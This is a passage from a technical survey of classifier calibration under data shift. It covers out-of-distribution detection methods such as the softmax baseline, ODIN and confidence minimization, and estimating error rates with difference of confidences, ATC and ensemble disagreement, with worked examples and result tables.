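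Ensembles were better calibrated than single models under shift, and models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones were better calibrated than those trained from scratch. Ensembles of fine-tuned models gave the best results overall. Fitting an ordinary temperature for each member before averaging worked best. Adding textures as well often worsened an ensemble's calibration, perhaps because averaging had already lowered its confidence.

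Training with label smoothing and a penalty on very confident predictions also helped, halving the ECE under shift on two of the photograph tasks without later correction. But Zhu and colleagues found that label smoothing made errors on familiar data harder to detect from confidence, so a hospital that uses confidence to choose cases for review should also check whether wrong predictions tend to get lower confidence than correct ones.

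### How large the remaining error is

The most recent measurements of ECE range from about 2% to more than 40%, depending on the model and the shift. Some of the lowest come from vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. *M-PFT* (2026) tested such models on four shifted versions of ImageNet: new photographs, sketches, artistic renditions, and images selected because they are hard to classify. The models' average ECE was 3.92% without any training on the task. Prompt tuning, which adapts the text descriptions using labelled examples, reduced it to 3.00%, and the paper's own method to 2.03%.

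These errors are small for such varied images, but the error on a single collection can be larger than the average. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that an untuned model had an average ECE of 4.43% across ten specialised image collections, but 9.12% on the satellite images among them.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found much larger calibration errors when they added simulated cloud to satellite and aerial images. They tested 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier on top of each. Some encoders had learned from satellite or aerial images (the specialised group) and others from everyday photographs (the general group). On two collections of colour images, both groups had an ECE of about 0.02 when the images were clear. Under heavy cloud, it rose to 0.44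 for the specialised group and 0.25 for the general group. The specialised encoders were therefore more overconfident under cloud, although this was not apparent from their calibration on clear images.

At the heaviest level of cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but a rule that hands over low-confidence images still handed over almost none. Temperature scaling and ensembles did not prevent the decline. The ensembles may have helped less than in 2019 because the encoder never changed, which would limit how much their members' predictions could differ. Replacing the simple classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

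Cloud can hide the features a classifier needs, whereas a sketch of a dog usually keeps the dog's outline. Vision-language models may also have seen many sketches and paintings during training. The low errors on ImageNet's variants are therefore good evidence about similar web images, but not about a malfunctioning sensor.

### What would settle the question for one deployment

As Ovadia and colleagues note, an engineer with enough labelled examples from the target data can measure and correct the gap between confidence and accuracy. Counting errors, as the auditor did in the second section, does not always require many labels when the confidence threshold is fixed. Suppose a tumour model gives a confidence of 0.99 to 300 cases from a new scanner, and a radiologist labels them. A rule that rejects the model for eight or more errors has less than a 2% chance of rejecting it if 99% of such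 answers are right, or of accepting it if only 95% are.

The model should also pass this test separately for each condition that could become more common, such as each scanner or age group. Testing ten conditions this way would take 3,000 labels.

An engineer who can't get labels from the target can still test whether a repair carries over between known sites. With labelled data from eight hospitals, they could fit the repair on seven, test it on the eighth, and repeat until each hospital has been the test site. A large gap at even one hospital would show that the repair can't be trusted to transfer. Eight good results would be encouraging but would not rule out frequent failures. If the repair failed at a quarter of all hospitals and the tests were independent, it would still pass all eight about 10% of the time.

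## Whether better calibration helps to detect unfamiliar inputs

The repairs in the previous section are for data to which the old labels still apply. When an input belongs to a new class, every label the model can choose is wrong, and the most a system can do is detect that the input is unfamiliar. Many researchers use confidence for this too. The definition of calibration doesn't imply that better calibration will help, and experiments give only limited support for the idea. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, make the usual argument that, because people are less confident in unfamiliar situations, a model with well-calibrated confidence "should also be able to identify out-of-distribution examples".

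### The softmax baseline

The simplest detector flags an input if its largest softmax probability is below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested this baseline by mixing familiar test inputs with inputs from other sources. The table shows some of their results.

| Classifier's task | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC | Average confidence on the unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | Photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
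| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | Photographs of scenes | 91% | 56% |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | Random noise | 88% | 77% |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 90% | 91% |
| Handwritten digits | Typeset characters | 85% | 92% |
| Newsgroup posts on 15 subjects | Posts on five other subjects | 75% | 65% |

The digit classifier's confidence averaged 91% on images of random noise. Its confidence on real digits was usually even higher, so a randomly chosen digit had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen noise image 90% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore warn that softmax probabilities are not directly useful as estimates of confidence, but they also found them surprisingly effective for detection.

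These results are evidence against the claim that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires calibrated confidence. All of these classifiers were badly overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, yet most still separated them well from familiar ones. The baseline did worse when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the familiar ones, as with the newsgroup posts.

### Calibration when every available answer is wrong

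A softmax classifier cannot be calibrated on a new class, such as the meerkat in the first section, because its predictions there are always wrong and its confidence would have to be zero. Even a uniform prediction, the most cautious one possible, is overconfident by 10 percentage points with ten classes and by 50 with two.

Calibration on familiar data also doesn't limit a model's confidence on unfamiliar data. Two classifiers could be perfectly calibrated on familiar inputs, with identical confidences between 0.6 and 0.95, but one could have a confidence of 0.5 on every unfamiliar input and the other 0.99. They would have the same ECE on any familiar test set, but if low confidence were used to detect unfamiliar inputs, the first would have an AUROC of 1 and the second an AUROC of 0.

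In practice, a system meets a mixture of known and unknown classes. Suppose that 10% of inputs belong to unknown classes. The model's confidence is close to 0.9 on 20% of the known inputs and 10% of the unknown ones, and it is right on 90% of those known inputs. Out of 1,000 inputs, 180 known and 10 unknown ones then have a confidence near 0.9. The model is right on 162 of these 190, or about 85%. In general,

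P(right | confidence) = P(known | confidence) × P(right | confidence, known)

Calibration on known data makes the last factor correct but doesn't affect the factor before it, which depends on how common unknown classes are. The next table shows this dependence for 1,000 inputs.

| Share of unknown classes | Known inputs near 0.9 | Unknown inputs near 0.9 | Right answers | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
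| 1% | 198 | 1 | 178 | 90% |
| 10% | 180 | 10 | 162 | 85% |
| 30% | 140 | 30 | 126 | 74% |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 90 | 60% |

An engineer who knew the share was 10% could replace 0.9 with 0.85, but 0.85 would be wrong if the share changed. The AUROC for detection would stay the same because it compares a random known input with a random unknown one.

Better detection of unknown inputs would help keep the model's confidence accurate in use. If only 1% of the unknown inputs had a confidence near 0.9, the chance of being right in the 10% case would be 162/181, or almost 90%. However, calibrating the model on known inputs doesn't ensure that it can separate them from unknown ones.

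Detectors can also be calibrated. *phepy* (2025), a study of such detectors, proposes that a score should rise in proportion to the share of familiar inputs, so that 90% of the inputs with a score of 0.9 are familiar. In one of its tests, adjusting the weight of artificial unfamiliar inputs greatly improved this calibration but slightly lowered the AUROC. A calibrated detector could supply the missing factor in the formula, but only for the mixture of inputs it was calibrated on.

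### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar ones

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, explain the difference between catching errors and detecting new classes by comparing the best possible rule for each. To catch errors, a system should hand over an input when its most likely label has too low a probability, which is Chow's rule from the second section. To detect new classes, it should reject an input x when

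p(x | known) / p(x | unknown) < P(unknown) / P(known)

Here p(x | known) is the density of known inputs at x, meaning how common inputs like x are among known inputs. The detection rule depends on this density, whereas Chow's rule depends on how clear the label is.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two bell-shaped classes on a line. Suppose, for example, that the classes are equally common, with centres at −3 and 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Unknown inputs make up 10% of the total and are spread evenly from −10 to 10. The detection rule then rejects any input with a density ratio below 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Suppose also that the system hands over any input with a confidence below 0.9.

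| Input | Confidence | Density ratio | To catch errors | To detect new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, at the centre of a class | Almost 1 | 4.0 | Accept | Accept |
| 0, halfway between the classes | 0.5 | 0.09 | Hand over | Reject |
| 8, far beyond both classes | Almost 1 | 0.00001 | Accept | Reject |
| 0, if the centres are at −1 and 1 | 0.5 | 4.8 | Hand over | Accept |

In the second row, the input is both ambiguous and unusual, so low confidence is a good sign of both. Zhu and colleagues think such cases explain why the softmax baseline works fairly well for both tasks. In the third row, confidence fails as a detector because the input 8 is much closer to one class than to the other, so its label would be almost certain if it belonged to either. That confidence is exactly right for known inputs, and better calibration on those inputs would not lower it. In the last row, the two classes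 overlap, and a detector based on confidence would reject an ordinary input.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) bases a broader criticism on these two kinds of failure. It distinguishes uncertainty about which known label is correct from uncertainty about whether the input comes from the known distribution. A classifier of cats and dogs might label an aeroplane "dog" with high confidence because the aeroplane has a feature that distinguishes dogs from cats.

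Many other detectors measure how far an input's internal representation is from those of the training examples. Li and colleagues argue that these fail for a related reason: nothing in training makes a classifier learn features that its task doesn't require. They trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. Its representations of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats, and a standard distance score separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537.

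They also tested networks trained on ImageNet. They used the unfamiliar images themselves to select the parts of the representation that best separated those images from familiar ones. This raised the AUROC of the distance score by more than 10 points on average, but a selection that worked well for one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others. The network therefore contained some of the useful information, but nobody could have picked it out without knowing what the unfamiliar images would be.

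Li and colleagues conclude that there is no simple fix, and that larger models, ensembles and training on outliers don't solve the underlying problem. Their argument shows why good calibration can't guarantee detection, but confidence can still be useful as a detector because ambiguity and unfamiliarity often occur together. They note that simple scores such as softmax confidence remain highly competitive, even on more sophisticated benchmarks. How well such a score works depends on which unfamiliar inputs turn up, which fits the results on learnability in the fourth section.

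### Training and adjusting confidence for detection

If ordinary confidence isn't designed for detection, researchers can try to reshape it. DeVries and Taylor gave a network a second output, a confidence c between 0 and 1, and let it "ask for hints" during training. A hint mixes the correct answer into the network's prediction:

new prediction = c × prediction + (1 − c) × correct answer

The training loss is the cross-entropy of the new prediction plus a penalty of −λ log c, where λ controls how strongly hints are penalized. Suppose λ is 1 and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.2. Without a hint, the loss is 1.61. With c = 0.625, the new probability is 0.5 and the total loss falls to 0.69 + 0.47 = 1.16. If the network had given the correct class a probability of 0.9, any hint would have raised the loss. Training therefore encourages low values of c on inputs that the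 network tends to get wrong.

DeVries and Taylor trained three types of network to read house numbers and tested them on a combination of five other image collections. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar images, the networks accepted between 12.2% and 15.7% of the unfamiliar images using softmax confidence, and between 4.2% and 5.3% using the learned confidence, c. This clear improvement is not evidence that calibration helps, because c is useful for ranking inputs but isn't the probability of a correct answer. In the example above, the best value of c is 0.625 although the network gave the correct class a probability of only 0.2, and a different penalty for hints would change that value.

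A more direct approach is to train the classifier to give every class the same probability on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues did this with noise, and Outlier Exposure, a method from 2018, does it with a collection of unrelated images. *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (Choi, Tajwar and colleagues, 2023) replaced these outliers with unlabelled images from the data the model would face in use, which included both known and unknown classes.

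It may seem harmful to lower the confidence on known images as well, but the ordinary training on labelled images counteracts this. Suppose known images are equally common in both sets, and the term for low confidence has a weight of λ. For each known image, the prediction with the lowest loss is then

(true probabilities + λ × uniform probabilities) / (1 + λ)

With ten classes and λ = 0.5, an image whose class is certain should get a confidence of (1 + 0.5 × 0.1) / 1.5 = 0.70. An unknown image appears only in the unlabelled set, so its confidence should be 0.10. A threshold of 0.5 would then separate known from unknown images perfectly, even though the model is underconfident by 30 percentage points on the known ones.

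Choi and colleagues intend the model to be underconfident. They prove that, with ideal training, its confidence never exceeds the true probability of the most likely label, and they argue that this is better than perfect calibration for a system that can decline to answer. On CIFAR-100, their version raised the average AUROC for detection across four image collections from 70.3% to 99.2%, while the classifier's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 71.2%.

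These conditions were very favourable because the unlabelled images came from the same collections as the test images. Detection was much harder when the new classes resembled the old ones. When Choi and colleagues trained on half of CIFAR-100's classes and treated the other half as unknown, their method had an AUROC of 74.3%, slightly below the 75.4% for plain softmax confidence. It also lowered accuracy from 78.3% to 71.8%. On a similar split of CIFAR-10, it improved the AUROC from 75.7% to 81.2%.

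ODIN, a method from the 2017 paper *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, works on a trained classifier. It slightly alters each image to raise the classifier's confidence in its answer, and this confidence tends to rise more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. It also uses temperature scaling, but to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones rather than to calibrate confidence.

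A temperature suited to detection can be very different from one that calibrates. At a high temperature T, a classifier with K classes has a confidence of roughly

1/K + (largest logit − average logit) / (K × T)

Suppose a three-class model's largest logit exceeds the other two by 6 and 14 on a familiar image, and by 7 and 8 on an unfamiliar one. At T = 1, the confidences are 0.9975 and 0.9988, so the familiar image wrongly gets the lower confidence. At T = 1,000, they are 0.3356 and 0.3350, so the unfamiliar image correctly gets the lower one. The order changes because a higher temperature gives the classes with lower logits more influence, as in the third section. With other logits, raising the temperature could equally make the order worse.

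A temperature of 1,000 would make a classifier very badly calibrated. To be well calibrated, a ten-class classifier that is right on 94% of familiar images needs an average confidence of about 0.94 on them. At T = 1,000, its confidence would be close to 0.10 on every image, giving an ECE of about 0.84. A user could still detect unfamiliar images by setting a threshold that separates tiny differences in confidence, but couldn't use the confidence values in the cost rule or to estimate accuracy.

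### What better detection can cost

Zhu and colleagues tested whether methods for detecting new classes also help to catch errors on known ones. Their paper extends the group's earlier study, described in the third section, which found that several calibration methods made errors harder to catch. The next table lists some of their results beside Choi and colleagues' detection results for the same methods. Both columns give the AUROC for classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. The two groups used different networks, so values can be compared only within a column.

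| Method | Detecting new classes (Choi and colleagues) | Catching errors (Zhu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 70.3% | 84.9% |
| Energy score, which combines all the logits | 76.0% | 76.8% |
| Largest logit, without the softmax | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| Outlier Exposure | 81.1% | 83.8% |
| ODIN | 84.5% | 69.0% |

ODIN was the best of these methods at detecting new classes and the worst at catching errors. A hospital that used it to choose cases for review would find more images of unknown diseases but miss more mistakes on known ones. Zhu and colleagues point out that most inputs to a deployed system usually come from known classes, so the harm from the missed mistakes could outweigh the benefit of detecting more unknown diseases.

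They give two reasons for the losses. First, training a model to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs can bring its confidence in right and wrong answers on familiar inputs closer together. Second, scores of how typical an input is tend to accept common but ambiguous inputs, as in the last row of the table with the two bell-shaped classes.

The size of the loss varies a lot between methods. Outlier Exposure lowered the AUROC for catching errors by only 1.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network. Zhu and colleagues report that their flat-minima training improved calibration, error-catching and the detection of new classes, so the three goals don't always conflict.

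Huang, Park and Simeone (2024), in *Calibrating Bayesian Learning via Regularization, Confidence Minimization, and Selective Inference*, measured calibration and detection on the same models. They trained ordinary networks and Bayesian ones, which use the variational inference described in the previous section. For some of these networks, they added a penalty for miscalibration to the training loss. The familiar images came from CIFAR-100 and the unfamiliar ones from Tiny ImageNet.

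The penalty reduced the ECE by more than 20% for the ordinary network and by 50% for the Bayesian one. Detection did not reliably improve with calibration, most notably in the Bayesian network. Huang and colleagues explain that the penalty uses only familiar data, and warn that methods that improve either calibration or detection may harm the other. Their results are stronger evidence that better calibration doesn't reliably help detection than that it usually hurts it. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) repeats these findings in nearly the same words, so it isn't independent confirmation.

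To improve detection, Huang and colleagues also trained the networks to have low confidence on 6,000 images from Tiny ImageNet. The networks then distinguished other Tiny ImageNet images from familiar ones almost perfectly. This training can make a model too cautious on familiar images, so the researchers added a selector that rejects inputs on which the confidence is likely to be inaccurate. Compared with an ordinary network, the complete system had 25% better accuracy, a 20% lower ECE and 50% better detection, but it rejected about half of the familiar images, which would be too many for most hospitals to review by hand.

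Two studies from 2026 differ on whether better calibration helps to detect unfamiliar inputs. *VOLTA* (2026), which compares methods for estimating uncertainty, describes a trade-off between detection and calibration. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, two competing methods were better at detection than the paper's own method, with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.86, but their calibration was considerably worse, with ECEs above 0.04. When the familiar and unfamiliar classes both came from Tiny ImageNet, the paper's method had an AUROC of only 0.57, comparable to the best of the others.

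*Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) reports that training a network both to be calibrated and to separate right answers from wrong ones also made it better at rejecting new classes. Calibration and detection can therefore improve at the same time. The result doesn't show that calibration caused the better detection, because the method also trains the network to group images of the same class, which changes how it represents images.

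### Scores from several layers

Some newer detectors try to use information from a network's earlier layers that its final output leaves out. In *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) compress the activity in each of several layers and group similar patterns. From these groups, they estimate which classes each layer's activity suggests. They then compare these estimates across all the layers with the typical pattern for the class the network predicted, and give the input a low score if the match is poor.

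They also tested a detector that measures distances in several layers and learns from examples how to combine the distances. The table shows AUROCs for a Vision Transformer trained on CIFAR-100.

| Score | Catching errors | Detecting photographs of places | Detecting house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Match across layers | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Distance detector, fitted on examples of the same problem | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
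| Distance detector, fitted on the other unfamiliar collection | – | 0.03 | 0.51 |

The match across layers detected images of places better than softmax confidence did, although it was underconfident on familiar images. On an older type of network, the two scores performed within 0.01 of each other at detecting each unfamiliar collection. Softmax confidence was better at catching errors on both types of network.

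The distance detector's results show how misleading it can be to judge a detector on the data used to build it. When Capelli and colleagues fitted it on photographs of places, it detected other photographs of places almost perfectly. When they fitted it on house numbers instead, its AUROC for places was 0.03, so it rated the unfamiliar photograph as more familiar in 97% of pairs. Testing it only on house numbers would not have revealed this failure.

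### New classes and known classes that look different

Rejecting an input from a new class is always right. But an unfamiliar-looking input from a known class, such as the unfamiliar breed of ape in the first section, may still get the correct label. Choi and colleagues report that an ordinary classifier was right on 56.4% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on 63.1% of tissue images from two hospitals that were missing from the training data. A perfect OOD detector would reject all of these images. For every 1,000 tissue images, it would send a pathologist 631 that the classifier had labelled correctly and 369 that it had labelled incorrectly.

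Some evaluations nevertheless treat the two cases alike. Capelli and colleagues include corrupted images of known classes among the inputs that a detector should flag. They set the threshold to accept 95% of the Vision Transformer's correct answers on clean images. With softmax confidence, the system then accepted 84% of the images with the mildest corruption and 65% of those with the worst. They describe softmax as overconfident in this test, but the acceptance rate can't establish that because it doesn't measure how many of the accepted answers were wrong. If the network still recognises a slightly blurred apple, it should be confident and the system should accept the answer.

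When unfamiliar inputs belong to classes the model knows, its answers can be right, so calibration has its usual meaning. A hospital with a new scanner needs to know which diagnoses are still reliable, and methods for catching errors help more with this than a detector of unfamiliar images. Choi and colleagues adapted their method to catch errors by lowering the model's confidence on validation images it had misclassified. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, accuracy on the 90% of images with the highest confidence rose from 59.6% to 64.1%. Overall accuracy also rose, from 56.4% to 59.4%, so about two-thirds of the gain came from a better classifier and the rest from a better choice of which 10% to hand over.

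A system that may receive both kinds of input can estimate the two factors in the mixture formula separately. Suppose a detector estimates a 60% chance that an image belongs to a known class, and the classifier is right 95% of the time on images from known classes. The chance of a correct answer is then 0.6 × 0.95, or 57%, and the system should hand the image over if mistakes would be serious. This works only if the detector responds to new classes and not to blur or a new scanner. When building the detector, an engineer could therefore include altered images of known classes among the familiar examples, and check that the detector still accepts such images.

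## Whether better calibration helps to predict a model's error rate

A hospital that installs a new scanner also wants to know how often its classifier will be wrong on the new scans. If the classifier is calibrated on those scans, its average confidence equals its accuracy. But many classifiers lose their calibration when the data change, so researchers have looked for estimates of the error rate that still work when calibration fails. Calibrating the classifier on known data improves some of these estimates a lot and others hardly at all.

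### Three estimates from the same confidences

Suppose an image classifier with several classes assigns every answer a confidence of either almost 1.00 or 0.40. An engineer runs it on 1,000 labelled source images and 1,000 unlabelled target images.

| | Images at 1.00 | Images at 0.40 | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 900 | 100 | 94% | 90% |
| Target | 750 | 250 | 85% | unknown |

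The simplest estimate of the target accuracy is the average confidence, 85%. This is probably too high, since the classifier is already overconfident by 4 points on the source images.

Guillory and colleagues allow for this overconfidence with a method called difference of confidences. It subtracts the fall in average confidence from the source accuracy:

estimated accuracy = 90% − (94% − 85%) = 81%

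The estimate is right if the classifier is overconfident by the same 4 points on the target images. Garg and colleagues print this formula with the opposite sign, probably by mistake. In this example, their version would give a drop in the error rate from 10% to 1% when confidence falls.

Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses the source labels to choose a confidence threshold. The share of source images with confidence below the threshold must equal the source error rate. That rate is 10% here, so any threshold between 0.40 and 1.00 works. Of the target images, 25% have confidence below the threshold, so ATC estimates an error rate of 25%.

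The three estimates differ by up to 10 points although they use the same confidences. Which one is closest depends on how often the classifier is right at each confidence level, and that can't be measured from the unlabelled images. The table shows four possibilities. A positive number means the estimate is too high.

| Target accuracy at 1.00 and at 0.40 | Overall accuracy | Average confidence (85%) | Difference of confidences (81%) | ATC (75%) |
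|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 40% | 85% | 0 | −4 | −10 |
| 96% and 36% | 81% | +4 | 0 | −6 |
| 90% and 30% | 75% | +10 | +6 | 0 |
| 80% and 20% | 65% | +20 | +16 | +10 |

The classifier is calibrated on the target images in the first row and 4 points overconfident at both confidence levels in the second. If it was also right on 96% and 36% of the source images at these levels, only the mix of easy and hard images has changed. In the last two rows, the classifier has become more overconfident, as often happens when the data change, and ATC has the smallest error.

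ATC's estimate can be right even if many answers are on the wrong side of the threshold. In the third row, 75 of the answers above the threshold are wrong and 75 of those below it are right, so the number of answers above the threshold still equals the number of right answers. ATC is exact whenever the wrong answers above the threshold and the right answers below it are equal in number on the target data. They are always equal on the source data because the engineer chose the threshold to make them so.

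ATC also depends only on the order of the scores. If the engineer halved every confidence, the average confidence on the target images would fall to 42.5%, and the difference of confidences would give 85.5%. ATC would still give 75%, because its threshold would halve too. ATC therefore doesn't require confidence to match accuracy, even on the source data.

Garg and colleagues also tried negative entropy, Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, as the score. Unlike the largest softmax probability, it takes every class into account. For example, the three-class predictions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same largest probability, but their negative entropies are −0.69 and −1.04, so the second counts as less certain.

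ATC provably works in a simple model of a misleading clue. For example, a classifier might tell waterbirds from landbirds by the bird's shape, which is always reliable, and by the background, which usually fits the bird. When the background fits, the classifier is right and confident. When it doesn't, the classifier is less confident, and it is right only if the shape is distinctive enough. All the errors and all the answers below the threshold therefore come from images with an unusual background. If these images become three times as common, the wrong answers above the threshold and the right answers below it both triple, so they still balance. But if the most distinctive shapes also disappear from the target data, ATC can overestimate the accuracy.

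### What temperature scaling added

Guillory and colleagues tested ways to estimate the accuracy of 12 types of ImageNet classifier on natural shifts, including sketches, artistic renditions and video frames. Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an average error of 23 percentage points. The average error was 9.2 points for estimates based on average confidence and 7.2 points for those based on the difference of confidences.

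They reduced the error further, to 5.0 points, by using artificially corrupted images with known labels to learn how much accuracy falls for each point of lost confidence. If accuracy fell 1.5 points for each point of confidence, for example, the estimate in the running example would become 90% − 1.5 × 9%, or 76.5%. This correction works only if the artificial shifts somewhat resemble the real one. It did not help with a classifier that had already trained on heavily altered images.

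A method's success on artificial corruptions did not reliably predict its success on natural shifts. One competing method measured the distance between the classifier's internal representations of the source and target images. It did as well as the difference of confidences on new kinds of corruption, with an average error of 3.9 points, but worse than plain average confidence on natural shifts.

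All the methods failed on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs chosen because a classifier had mislabeled them. Accuracy was 87 points lower on average than on ordinary images. Average confidence mispredicted accuracy by 47.6 points. The difference of confidences was off by 38.9 points when its correction was learned from corrupted images, and by 29.3 points when it was learned from other natural shifts.

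Garg and colleagues then measured how much temperature scaling on source data helps each estimate. The table gives each estimate's average error in percentage points before and after scaling, using the entropy version of ATC. The image classifiers were DenseNets, a type of network from 2017, so the results show how the methods compared in 2022 and are not a guide to current models.

| Target data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
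|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 18.13 to 6.02 | 8.13 to 5.76 | 2.06 to 0.80 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 24.62 to 8.51 | 13.55 to 7.90 | 2.61 to 4.89 |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 16.50 to 11.91 | 13.87 to 11.08 | 4.21 to 3.87 |
| Satellite images from other years and regions | 33.53 to 12.84 | 5.94 to 4.45 | 3.02 to 2.72 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 18.32 to 10.46 | 14.43 to 10.14 | 3.81 to 4.21 |
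| Living things, new subtypes | 35.67 to 26.11 | 31.73 to 25.73 | 12.97 to 11.39 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 41.66 to 29.87 | 35.13 to 29.31 | 19.08 to 18.26 |

Average confidence benefited most from temperature scaling, which removed two-thirds of its error in predicting error rates on the natural ImageNet shifts. This is the best evidence in these experiments that calibrating a classifier on known data helps to predict its error rate on new data, even though it doesn't make the classifier calibrated on the new data.

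After scaling, the difference of confidences was only slightly better than average confidence on most of these datasets. Scaling usually brings the average source confidence close to the source accuracy, which leaves little overconfidence to subtract, so the two formulas give almost the same number. On the satellite images, however, the difference of confidences was off by 4.45 points and average confidence by 12.84, perhaps because scaling had left a larger gap between confidence and accuracy on the source images.

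ATC was usually much more accurate than either, even without scaling. Scaling improved it on the natural ImageNet shifts but nearly doubled its error on the corrupted images. For the version of ATC that uses the largest softmax probability, however, scaling reduced the error on the corrupted images from 3.34 to 2.53 points. Garg and colleagues note that with two classes temperature scaling can't affect ATC, because it leaves the order of the confidences unchanged. With more classes it can change the order, as the third section showed. ATC uses only the order, so any gain from scaling must come from a better order and not from a closer match between confidence and accuracy. Garg and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation of the effect with more than two classes to later work.

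The last two rows come from collections whose classes each contain several subtypes, some of them missing from the training data. For example, a network might learn "dog" from some breeds and then be tested on others. ATC again had the smallest error, but it was still off by 11 to 18 points. On new living things, a correction learned from shifts in familiar subtypes cut the error of the difference of confidences from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC's error was lower without any correction, at 10.2 points.

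### Estimating errors from disagreement

Ensemble disagreement, the other method mentioned in the first section, doesn't use confidence values. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained the same network twice and found that the share of inputs on which the two versions disagree is often close to their error rate. This is surprising because two networks that are each wrong on 10% of inputs could disagree on anywhere from 0% of inputs, if they made identical mistakes, to 20%, if they never erred on the same input.

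Nakkiran and Bansal reported the pattern in 2020 for networks trained on separate sets of examples. Jiang and colleagues showed that it nearly holds when both networks learn from the same examples and differ only in their random starting weights or the order of the examples. An engineer can therefore use the method without collecting a second labelled training set.

They also proved that calibration is enough to produce the pattern. The proof defines the group's confidence in a class as the share of networks that choose it when training is repeated a huge number of times. If this confidence is calibrated, the average disagreement between two networks equals the average error of one network.

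To prove this for two classes, take all the inputs for which 80% of the networks choose class 1. Two randomly chosen networks disagree when one of them chooses class 1 and the other class 2:

disagreement = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%

By calibration, 80% of these inputs belong to class 1, and on those the 20% of networks that choose class 2 are wrong. On the other 20% of inputs, the 80% of networks that choose class 1 are wrong:

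average error = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%

If a share q of the networks chooses class 1, the rate of disagreement between two networks and the average error of a single network are both 2q(1 − q). The two rates are equal at every value of q, so their averages over all inputs are also equal. This is because the true labels in a calibrated group vary in the same way as the answers of one more randomly chosen network, so a network disagrees with the labels as often as with another network. The 32% is the average error of a single network. A majority vote of all the networks would choose class 1 every time and be wrong on only 20% of these inputs.

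Now suppose that only 60% of these inputs belong to class 1. The networks still disagree 32% of the time, but their average error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 44%. In general, if a share r of the inputs belongs to class 1, then

average error − disagreement = (q − r) × (2q − 1)

Disagreement underestimates the error when the majority answer is right less often than the vote implies, and overestimates it when the majority is right more often. These gaps can cancel, so calibration is sufficient for disagreement to match the error, but not necessary. Jiang and colleagues show that the difference between error and disagreement is never larger than the class-aggregated calibration error, which resembles the ECE but counts the confidence in every class, not just the top one.

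They tested the theory on CIFAR-10 with 100 networks for each way of varying the training. Each network learned from 10,000 images.

| What differed between the networks | Error | Disagreement | Gap | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 1.2 points | 0.044 |
| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% | 1.3 points | 0.049 |
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% | 3.0 points | 0.098 |
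| Order of the images | 33.5% | 30.2% | 3.3 points | 0.101 |

The gap was larger where calibration was worse, as expected from the theory, but the bound was loose. Networks that shared their training images disagreed slightly too rarely, probably because they made more of the same mistakes. In further tests with various network designs, the error of such networks was typically between 1 and 1.3 times their disagreement, even on harder tasks where they got more than half of the images wrong.

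The theorem is about an average over many networks, but in practice a single pair was usually enough to predict the error rate. Jiang and colleagues infer that disagreement varies little from pair to pair, but they leave the reason as an open question.

They also tested the method on PACS, a collection of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches that share seven classes. They trained networks on one style and tested them on all four. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched the error in nine of the twelve changes of style. It failed to match when networks trained on photographs classified cartoons or sketches, and when networks trained on sketches classified photographs. Disagreement often matched the error better for pretrained networks than for networks trained from scratch, although one might expect shared pretraining to make networks fail on the same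 inputs.

In the comparison by Garg and colleagues, disagreement had an average error of 6.2 points on natural ImageNet shifts, about the same as average confidence after temperature scaling. On product reviews by new customers, disagreement was off by 17.9 points and scaled average confidence by 2.4. Temperature scaling can't improve an estimate from disagreement, because it doesn't change any model's answers.

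### The need for the missing labels

The theorem is useful only if there is reason to think the group of networks is calibrated on the target data. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that checking this requires labels from the target data, which the method was meant to avoid needing. Jiang and colleagues accept this objection and list it as a caveat. They think calibration can probably be assumed when the target data come from the same distribution as the training data, but labelled test data are also easiest to get in that case.

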